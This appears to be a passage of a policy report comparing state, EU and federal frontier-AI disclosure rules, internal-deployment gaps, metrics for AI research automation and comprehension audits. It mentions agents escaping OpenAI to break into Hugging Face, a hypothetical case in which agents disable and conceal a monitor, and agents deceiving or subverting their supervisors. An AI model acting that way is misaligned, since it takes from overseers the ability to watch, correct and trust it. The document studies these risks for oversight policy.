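| Who has the full duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Suppliers of models above 10^25 operations |
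| What the public gets | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model | Same, plus a list of registered developers | Same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; shortened framework and model report where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What only officials get | Incident reports; regular summaries of risk from internal use | Same, plus contact details | Same as New York | Notice that a model will cross the threshold; full framework and model report; incident reports |
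| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly | No yearly audit; outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

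#### Who escapes

The California Report warned against thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as its number of employees, because these could miss key players. It said the computing power used in training might be the most attractive test, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). California's legislators used computing power to define a frontier model but applied the main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York originally defined its large developers by computing power alone but switched to a revenue test in 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes.

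Because of the revenue test, a laboratory that raised billions from investors but sold nothing could train one of the world's most powerful models without publishing a safety framework. Releasing the model would require only a short report on matters such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. The laboratory would also have to report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three laws name only large developers.

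Anthropic offered a partial remedy in July 2025, when it proposed a federal transparency law. It suggested covering companies with annual revenue of around $100 million, or annual spending of around $1 billion on research and development or capital projects. The spending test would cover a laboratory that spends heavily before it has anything to sell.

#### What an audit covers

Illinois is the only state of the three to require audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can insist that they stay on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of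 receiving it.

The Illinois auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's disclosure requirements, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor does not have to assess whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe, so a developer with poor safeguards could pass if it described them honestly, just as a failing company can pass a financial audit if its accounts are accurate.

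In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate who may conduct AI audits but do not require any company to be audited. A developer might still want an audit because it can reduce the developer's legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

#### What counts as an incident

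The deadlines for reporting incidents vary a good deal, but the definition of an incident probably matters more. Inside Global Tech noted that the California Report had warned about the difficulty of defining "adverse events" and of giving governments enough resources to monitor the reports. All three states define a critical safety incident as one of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and death or injury results;
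- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

The first three seem not to cover the Hugging Face break-in, because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. The fourth might, but only if the agents deceived OpenAI as well as escaping from it, and if the episode revealed a materially greater danger of mass death or billion-dollar damage. OpenAI could reasonably argue either side, so the law's category for serious incidents may not have covered the most alarming AI incident of the year.

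#### How much the fines hurt

A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full requirements. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005 percent, while the European maximum would be $600 million. American regulators can fine a company separately for each violation, so repeated violations would cost more. Even so, a large developer could afford to pay the fine to avoid a sufficiently embarrassing disclosure.

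### Do these laws reach plans?

The frameworks are limited plans. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches them, and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally". It must also describe its internal governance. A good framework would therefore contain a safety condition and some information about who makes decisions. It need not contain a goal, a date, a measure of success or a stopping condition.

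California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a stopping condition in that framework, such as Anthropic's old promise to pause, would have some legal force. But a developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The possibility of a fine also gives a developer's lawyers a reason to keep firm promises out of the framework. A rule that punished companies for missing dated goals like those on Anthropic's roadmap might persuade them to stop setting any.

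Transparency reports come too late to contain plans, because a developer publishes one when it makes a model available to outsiders. By then, it has finished most of the work on the model. The confidential summaries for state officials cover assessments the company has already made of the risks from internal use.

California and New York use a developer's intentions only to decide whether it counts as a frontier developer. A company becomes one as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The legislators needed this wording so that a company couldn't escape its duties until the run was over. They didn't require the company to disclose its intention to anyone.

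New York law leaves more room to ask for further disclosures. Large developers must file a "disclosure statement" every two years, but this is essentially a registration form listing names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The amended text from the New York State Senate also lets the new AI office at the Department of Financial Services consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if these would help safety and transparency. The office could try to use that power to request training schedules or plans to automate research, though a company would probably object that the legislature never mentioned either.

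The European rules come closest to requiring a plan. A supplier must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be long before training ends. A company that has signed the Code must also estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions.

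Those estimates go to the Commission's AI Office. The public gets a shortened framework, and only where publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Kolt and colleagues proposed a similar division in 2024. The Act covers models that companies put on the European market, so it has less power over a model that an American company uses only internally.

### An imagined developer in 2027

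Suppose a company called Larkfield has $2 billion in revenue, offices in San Francisco, New York and Chicago, and customers in Europe. In January 2027 its board decides that AI agents should be doing most of its research by December. None of the American laws requires Larkfield to tell anyone. It must register in New York and Illinois that month, but the form's standard contents would not reveal the decision.

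In March, Larkfield starts training the model that will do the work. No state requires it to give notice of the training run. If Larkfield intends to sell the model in Europe, it has to notify the Commission that the model will cross the threshold. If it has signed the Code, it has also given the AI Office an estimate of when its models will reach a new tier of risk. Larkfield doesn't have to mention the board's plan to hand over the research in either document.

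The agents start work in June. Nobody outside the company can use the new model, so Larkfield hasn't "deployed" it and doesn't have to publish a transparency report. It must still send all three states a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months. Larkfield can choose another reasonable schedule by itself in California, but in New York and Illinois the regulator has to agree. Officials might learn about the automation from these summaries, depending on how much of it Larkfield includes in its assessments.

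Over the summer, Larkfield stops requiring a person to approve each change the agents make to its training code. If this is a material change to its framework, Larkfield must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. Someone who reads the company's website closely could then learn of the plan, about half a year after the board adopted it and after the agents have started work.

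In October the agents disable a monitor and conceal it. If Larkfield concludes that this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, it has 72 hours to inform New York and Illinois and 15 days to inform California. The regulators do not tell the public about the incident, but in later years each state will report on incidents in anonymised and aggregated form.

In December Larkfield releases a successor that the agents largely built, and publishes a transparency report on it. In the report, Larkfield has to summarise the new model's risks and how far outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't have to mention how it built the model. Larkfield could in principle complete its entire plan, from the board's vote to the finished product, without ever telling the public that the plan existed.

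An honest company might volunteer all this, as OpenAI did with its 2028 goal. The law also forbids Larkfield from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it could decline to comment on the plan but couldn't deny it in any way that misrepresented the danger.

### The first year of SB 53

The large developers have published frameworks under SB 53, and a company can meet its duty to publish a transparency report by including the required information in a system card. SB 53 sets no quality standard for frameworks, so the weaknesses that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found at Meta and xAI may be legal.

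The confidential filings are harder to judge because Californians can't use the state's public records law to obtain incident reports or summaries of risk from internal use. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated details of the incidents it has reviewed. About half a dozen companies are likely to be reporting, so the office may find it difficult to say anything informative without identifying one of them.

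In the one prominent lawsuit so far, California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. This is weak evidence that the state is enforcing disclosure, because a suit over a break-in could rest on laws other than SB 53. SB 53's penalties cover failures to publish, report incidents, tell the truth and follow a company's own framework.

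Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published their study of the law in November, while California was still deciding how to apply it. They identify several early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years: which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident information. The first choice is still open because the Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It could then address the case of a laboratory with no revenue.

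In the study, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues treat SB 53 as a first step. They want California to get better at evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Each of these corresponds to a gap in Larkfield's story. Since the study, one of the writers has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, and another to Anthropic, which has to file them.

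### What investors have to know

Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law because both make companies disclose information and leave other people to judge the products, rather than letting officials decide which ones are good. In one respect, though, securities law requires companies to disclose more about the future.

A company that offers shares to the American public must publish a prospectus that describes the material risks of the investment and the main purposes for which it intends to use the money. A developer raising $30 billion mainly to build data centres for automated research would have to say so in general terms. Buyers can sue over false statements and material omissions, and the damages can easily exceed the $1 million that California may seek for a violation of SB 53.

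A prospectus is for people deciding whether to buy shares. A danger to the public is material only if it would affect their decision, for example because a disaster would lead to lawsuits or a ban. Companies also tend to list every risk their lawyers can identify, so a reader may learn that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm without learning how likely the company thinks that is, or what would make the company stop development. Companies commonly say they will spend at least part of the money they raise on "general corporate purposes." A developer that stays private does not have to publish a prospectus.

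### Washington and the states

Congress could replace the state laws with a single national one, but it has not done so. *The Patchwork Myth*, a Commonplace opinion piece that favours letting states experiment, reports that in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against one attempt to override state AI laws, and that Congress dropped another from the annual defence bill after strong public opposition. President Trump then issued an executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". The order also threatened to withhold federal grants from states that had such laws.

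The administration argues that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Its supporters cite the more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025. Commonplace replies that only 136 of that year's bills became law, and only 26 of those regulated private development or use. State rules for frontier models hardly differ, because the three states copied one another. OpenAI has endorsed their approach as the basis for a national standard, an idea it calls "reverse federalism". In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

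By June 2026 the White House had shown no sign of suing a state or withholding money under the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). State legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before, and some sponsors were Republicans.

The most serious federal proposal that year was the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in draft on 4 June. It would apply the states' approach to frontier models nationwide, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's main elements as transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification organisations. In return, for three years, the act would restrict state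 laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Leading members of both parties criticised the draft harshly.

A national law would close the gaps between states, and companies couldn't escape it by moving from one to another. People who want companies to disclose their plans still have reason to be wary of this exchange, because three years is a long time in AI. A state that discovered in 2027 that it needed to know about automated research would have to wait for Congress to require disclosure. The state laws also already avoid much of the duplication that worries companies. Regulators in all three states can let a developer report incidents under an equivalent federal rule once one exists, though in Illinois the federal rule must also include independent audits.

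The companies have been inconsistent about what they want. Several had praised the state laws or called for stronger ones in the preceding months, but in late September 2026 the companies' executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

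### California's proposal to go further

California's leaders no longer think SB 53 is enough. In September 2026 Newsom asked four experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, to advise on strengthening it. The recommendations he released on 18 November would have the state set baseline standards instead of relying on companies to design their own precautions, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Independent testers would examine models during training and development as well as at release. The state could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out such a shutdown.

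The recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on large-scale risks and supports the plan, says the state could limit how much computing power a company uses to have AI systems do AI research. Companies would find it hard to avoid disclosing their plans under such a cap, because officials would need to know how much automated research a company is doing to enforce the limit, and how much it intends to do to prevent a breach. Larkfield would have to talk to the state before June, and probably before March.

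None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to follow through. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override the state soon and sees a court challenge as the greater danger. He also thinks fully automated AI research could become possible as early as the summer of 2027. If it happens that soon, California has about half a year to pass a law, set up the office that enforces it, and decide what companies have to measure.

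## What should companies report about using AI to build AI?

Larkfield, the imagined developer, could hand most of its research to unreleased AI agents without telling the public. Many people who want companies to disclose their plans consider this the most important gap in the law. A developer usually uses its strongest model inside the company first, where it can help build the next one.

A company can also give a model more freedom internally than customers do. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers often use internal versions that comply with any request, and that these versions may be able to rewrite code or launch training runs. Decisions about internal use also affect which products the public gets later, and how soon.

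In September 2026 a group of 22 researchers, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton, described how the pace of AI progress could change abruptly. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), defines an "intelligence explosion" as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Better AI systems would act as a larger and faster research staff and build still better systems. But discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones, which would work against this acceleration.

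Economists express the balance between these two forces as a number, r. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

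Other bottlenecks may well exist, such as training runs that last for months or a shortage of computing power for experiments. The estimates of r are also uncertain, and companies hold much of the data that would improve them, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. This is why Chan and colleagues want governments to get information about automated research before doing anything else. They cite Anthropic's own figures, which show that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

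### Three gaps in the rules

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper examined the European rules, the California and New York laws, and a federal bill called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps in how these measures treat internal deployment.

The first is unclear scope. California and New York require a company to review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. It might refer to hours of use, the number of staff, or how much the company relies on the results. The federal bill would bar noncompliant companies from deploying a model, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban wouldn't stop a company from using its model internally.

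Second, the rules assume that a product stays much the same between checks. Suppose a company assesses a research agent in January, then trains it on internal code and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March it may be a very different system, although no single change looked important. Both state laws let the company set its own criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures, and the European Code similarly relies on the company's judgement.

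The third gap is that regulators don't know which internal models exist. Nobody outside a company notices these models the way customers and journalists notice a public product. Officials may have the power to demand a model's code and test results, but they have to know about the model first. Through registration, New York learns which companies to watch, but not which systems they run. The confidential summaries of internal risk that companies must file leave out the underlying test data, so officials have to trust the company's description.

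Legislators could close the first gap by basing duties on the kind of work a system does, such as work the company depends on, but they would need the company to report this honestly. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model internally would be easier to verify but might cover the wrong systems. An agent that sorts millions of emails could exceed the limit while a few agents that rewrite training code stayed below it.

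### A list of questions for companies

Even a law with full coverage would need to specify what companies should report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions in four categories. The questions apply to any model that does "privileged" work inside a developer, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. Otherwise, a company could stop reporting on a model once it went on sale, while still using the model to build its successor.

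| Category | Example question | Benefit | Risk to the company | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Is the internal model a relative of a public one? | Outsiders can infer what safety training it probably had | Rivals learn of a new training run before release | Delay: tell auditors and regulators first, and publish later |
| Usage | What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review? | Outsiders can judge how far an error might spread | The answer may reveal secret methods or attract criticism | Summary in public, with details for trusted third parties |
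| Safety mitigations | Has the company tested whether a model can consistently fool its monitors? | Outsiders gain assurance and may spot weaknesses | Attackers, or the model itself, could learn how to evade the safeguards | Redacted public account, with full documents sent securely to third parties |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden, such as a model changing its own weights? | Outsiders see whether the company has considered the main dangers | The answer may expose poor internal controls | Summary in public and a confidential outside review |

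These remedies protect a company's secrets better than its reputation. Charnock and colleagues concede that a regulator can still find a company's practices inadequate when the report is confidential. They also warn that a company required to publish findings about its own governance may choose not to examine it closely.

Under the proposal, companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. The report would preferably be separate from the system card, which is published only with a release and may omit work unrelated to that model. Companies that won't answer every question should prioritise four: which worrying behaviours they monitor for and how they would respond, how their internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards are in place, and how much of the training pipeline humans review.

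Of those four, only the planned response to worrying behaviour concerns the future. It could contain the stopping condition that most published plans lack. The other three describe the present, but could easily be extended to cover the next quarter. European rules provide a precedent, since the Code already requires companies to describe in their model reports how they expect to use a model, including to develop other models.

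The obvious weakness is that companies would be describing themselves. Outsiders can sometimes look for themselves, as the evaluator METR has since done with internal models at four developers. Charnock and colleagues also believe that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could later be used against them. That seems optimistic, because a company that fears new limits on automation has a strong reason to understate how much it automates, and often nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or something went wrong.

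### What the numbers can show

Descriptions are hard to compare from one quarter to the next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking automation, the pace of progress and the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

One of the simplest metrics is the capital share of research spending:

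> capital share = computing costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 80 percent. If computing costs rise to $18 billion the next year and other costs stay the same, the share reaches 90 percent. The rise may have happened because AI agents took over work that the company would otherwise have hired people to do, because the company paid for an enormous training run, or because chip prices went up. To tell these explanations apart, a regulator would need to know how much of the extra $10 billion the company spent on running agents.

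How researchers spend their time is a more direct measure. Software could record how much of the day staff spend writing code, directing agents and reviewing the agents' work. A large shift from writing code to directing and reviewing agents would be strong evidence of automation, and the hours of review would show how much oversight people were attempting. However, these records wouldn't distinguish careful review from skimming, and employees may not want software monitoring their screens.

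Several other metrics could help to fill in the picture.

| Metric | What it could show | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Division of computing power | Whether internal agents are using more of it, compared with customers | Demand from customers may have changed |
| Researcher headcount | Whether the company needs fewer people, and has fewer to check the work | Numbers may hold up until AI can do the last difficult tasks |
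| Defects in AI-produced work, by level of human review | Whether errors are getting past reviewers | Reviewers may miss the same errors every time |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether agents need closer supervision | Agents may hide attempts, so a low count can mean poor detection |
| Permission lists | Which actions agents may take without approval | Staff may grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them |

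Chan and colleagues recommend that governments start with confidential reporting of subversion attempts, AI's part in high-stakes decisions, the division of computing power, and the capital share. Companies consider some of this highly sensitive, and in 2024 many stopped publishing how much computing power they used in the first stage of training. Industry-wide totals would expose less, but they could hide the fact that one company was automating much faster than the rest.

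A greater problem is that most of these metrics measure automation that has already happened. They can also miss a sudden acceleration in progress. A company might automate everything except choosing research directions and find that progress barely speeds up, because people still have to make that choice. If AI then learned to make it, progress could accelerate dramatically while the metrics hardly changed.

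### Reading OpenAI's 46 percent

OpenAI wants the law to require all AI laboratories to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement, and it has begun publishing its own. In a report of 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

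A regulator could reasonably infer that agents were doing more research without human intervention and that supervision at OpenAI deserved a closer look. Other figures in the report strengthen this inference. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, or more than 45 hours of activity for one person to keep track of. That was 11 times as much as in May.

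The regulator could not conclude that the agents had become twice as good. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, and such a change could have a large effect because success varies so much by task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

Imagine that agents always complete 80 percent of monitoring jobs and 10 percent of coding jobs. If monitoring makes up 19 percent of the tasks in March and 51 percent in October, the overall rate goes from 23 to 46 percent with no improvement at all:

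> March: 0.19 × 80 + 0.81 × 10 ≈ 23
>
> October: 0.51 × 80 + 0.49 × 10 ≈ 46

If researchers give better agents harder work, the success rate will instead understate how much the agents have improved.

The 46 percent figure covers only tasks that people chose to give to agents, so it doesn't measure AI's share of OpenAI's research. Even if it applied to all the hours researchers work, and agents finished their share instantly, people would still have to do the other 54 percent, so the same research programme would go at most 1.9 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54).

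More direct evidence on the pace of progress suggests a smaller change. The Russian technology site iXBT reports, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), that OpenAI's internal version of an index of AI capabilities had risen at a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The research group Epoch AI, which created the index, put the rate at 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough, but the difference does not look like an explosive acceleration.

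People also still supplied most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. If choosing ideas is the last bottleneck, a few remarks like these may be more informative than the 46 percent figure.

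To learn what the headline figure means, a regulator would need OpenAI to report some further numbers:

- the success rate on a fixed set of tasks, repeated each quarter, to separate better agents from different requests;
- the share of all research work that goes to agents, including decisions about what to study;
- how often people had to intervene, which in OpenAI's September report was at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks;
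- the proportion of changes to training code that a person reviewed, and the defects that turned up afterwards;
- attempts by agents to get around controls, along with how much of their activity the company monitors;
- the same success rates for safety research and for work on making models more capable, to show whether safety is keeping up.

### When should a number stop the work?

If these figures showed that people reviewed only 30 percent of changes to the training code, a regulator would have no agreed standard for deciding whether that was acceptable, or whether work should stop at 20 percent or 5. Companies set some thresholds for AI's ability to do research, but define them differently. Anthropic's depends partly on AI doubling the pace of progress. OpenAI's "High" level, as Chan and colleagues quote it, describes a model as useful to every researcher as a very good mid-career engineer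 would have been in 2024.

In one OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a 2024 model and such an engineer's help. This result suggests the company is close to its own "High" level, but it doesn't show when automated research becomes too dangerous to continue.

In October, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposed a different test: work should stop when the people responsible for it can't explain it. The paper notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said what value of its published metrics would lead it to impose any limits.

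In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and study it before notifying the team. The team then has something like an oral exam at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. Its members must explain the design, what the code does, why they made their choices and how they interpreted the results. They may use AI to find and display documents but not to answer questions. At least one of them must understand each important aspect of the work, but nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can.

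The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the team would pause the work, and the company could not release anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team had fixed the problem. If failures were repeated, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw earlier releases.

The auditors don't need to examine everything. If a share f of a company's work would fail an audit, n random audits have a 1 − (1 − f)^n chance of finding at least one failure. If f is 25 percent, 17 audits each quarter would find a failure 99 percent of the time. If f is 5 percent, they would find one only 58 percent of the time, and it would take 90 audits to reach 99 percent. The auditors would therefore have to look for warning signs, such as a sharp drop in the time people spend reading agents' work.

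Bodkin and colleagues looked for such signs in public software projects from 224 organisations working on AI. In June 2026, changes with detectable AI use received 36 percent as many review comments per line as code had in early 2024, and changes without it received 46 percent as many. The decline fits their worry that people are struggling to keep up, but it is indirect evidence. Reviewers may need to say less about cleaner code, and the leading companies may supervise their private work differently.

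A team might cram for the examination, so the proposal keeps the notice short and has auditors ask what people understood when they approved the work. Managers might blame individuals for a failure, so the proposal also forbids punishing those individuals. A harder problem is that auditors may be reluctant to fail a company that pays them or can withdraw their access. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be compulsory audits by someone the company does not choose.

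There is also disagreement about whether people need to understand the work at all. Some developers want AI to do research without human inspection, and they could argue that AI reviewers will eventually catch more errors than tired engineers. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate, so people should remain responsible until someone does. That is a sensible default while agents sometimes deceive the people supervising them. But it would limit research to the speed at which people can learn, which would immediately hurt a company racing its competitors.

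A pass would show that somebody understood a change, but not that the change was safe. The auditors would still have to judge how much understanding is enough, though they could question the people involved before deciding. No frontier developer has tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot in which the company would review and respond to the findings but wouldn't have to halt anything, so the pilot wouldn't test whether a company would hold back a model because its own staff couldn't explain it.

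## What do governments disclose about their own AI plans?

The governments that would collect these reports from companies have AI plans of their own. A government may plan to use AI in public services, use it in defence and intelligence, test companies' models, or develop frontier AI, either itself or by directing the companies that build it. The US government publishes a good deal about AI in public services and much less about the other three.

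| Kind of plan | What the American public gets | What it does not get |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | Agency strategies, compliance plans, yearly inventories of uses, reasons for waiving safeguards | Start dates for planned uses; details that information law exempts |
| Defence and intelligence | Reports by Congress's auditors; an unclassified report on advanced AI, due by 31 January 2027 | An inventory of uses; classified annexes |
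| Testing companies' models | Announcements of agreements; an occasional benchmark | The testing framework, its legal basis, and the federal testing centre's recent results |
| Building or directing frontier AI | Whatever officials choose to announce | Everything else |

### Public services

The rules for civilian agencies come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), requires the largest agencies to publish AI strategies that include their most important current and planned uses. Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses every year and a plan for complying with the rules every two years. The strategies were due by 30 September 2025, and the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and State were among those that produced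 one, according to the National Law Review.

Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency has to test such a system, assess its effects, and stop using it if it fails the minimum requirements. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement but can't delegate that decision, and the agency has to publish a summary of the reasons. A federal benefits office therefore has a stopping condition and a named decision-maker, both of which frontier developers have mostly left vague in their own plans. The stopping condition is weakened, however, because the officer may grant a waiver if compliance would unacceptably impede critical operations.

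The inventories also disclose some plans. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to include systems they are still developing or buying, and to state what problem each should solve and what benefits they expect. The form has a field for when a system started operating but none for when a planned one will start. Agencies may withhold details that information law exempts from disclosure, but not to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment.

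US federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up from 1,757 for 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). They had deployed or piloted 1,818 of these, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies were still preparing the rest or had already retired them.

Nobody outside the government knows how many uses there are, so it is hard to say how complete this record is. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studied the inventory for the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that the increase probably reflects both more use of AI and better reporting, as well as NASA's contribution. NASA went from about 18 uses to 425, which accounts for more than a fifth of the total increase. Agencies also differ substantially in how they disclose high-impact uses. They can report 20 common uses collectively,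 including writing code with AI, so the total understates how much AI they use.

The inventories can also be late. OMB first told agencies to post them by 2 December 2025, but a government shutdown delayed them, FedScoop reported. The new deadline was 28 January 2026, and the Environmental Protection Agency missed it by 13 days, judging by the release date on EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026).

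Britain asks for more detail than the United States does, but about fewer systems. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which public bodies explain how a tool works, why they use it and who is responsible for it. The government made it compulsory for central departments in February 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. That total isn't directly comparable with the American one, because the British standard covers only tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. Even so, 33 is a poor result after the standard had been compulsory for almost a year. Departments can also claim exemptions, including for national security.

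The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the police start using an army's surveillance tool, the exemption no longer covers it. The Act also sets up a public register of high-risk systems, but entries about law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see.

### Defence and intelligence

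The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish AI inventories, but American defence law comes closer than the civilian rules to requiring a plan for the most advanced AI. Section 1535 of the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior civilian and military leaders (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025). The committee must develop a policy on AI systems more advanced than any that now exist, including AGI. It must also forecast how the technology will develop, study what adversaries are doing, and write a strategy with measurable goals, resource requirements and ways for people to override the systems.

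The deputy secretary of defence must report the findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The published part could be one of the most informative AI plans any government has released, but it could also be nearly empty, because the act allows a classified annex and doesn't limit what officials may put there. The section doesn't require the Pentagon to say what would make it stop.

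Section 1533 of the same act requires an assessment of the Pentagon's major AI systems by 2028 and then a briefing to Congress, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold note that many of the act's nearly two dozen AI provisions focus on speeding up adoption.

For now, much of what the public knows about military AI comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. In October 2026 it reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including systems that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the projects said their requirements didn't match the department's own principles for responsible AI. Officials on three didn't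 know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that the office that promotes those principles had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in its strategy were unfinished in April. A council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

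Ten projects can't represent 300, and some were at an early stage. But a published strategy would probably not have mentioned any of these problems. The GAO found them because it could question the people doing the work, and it published their answers.

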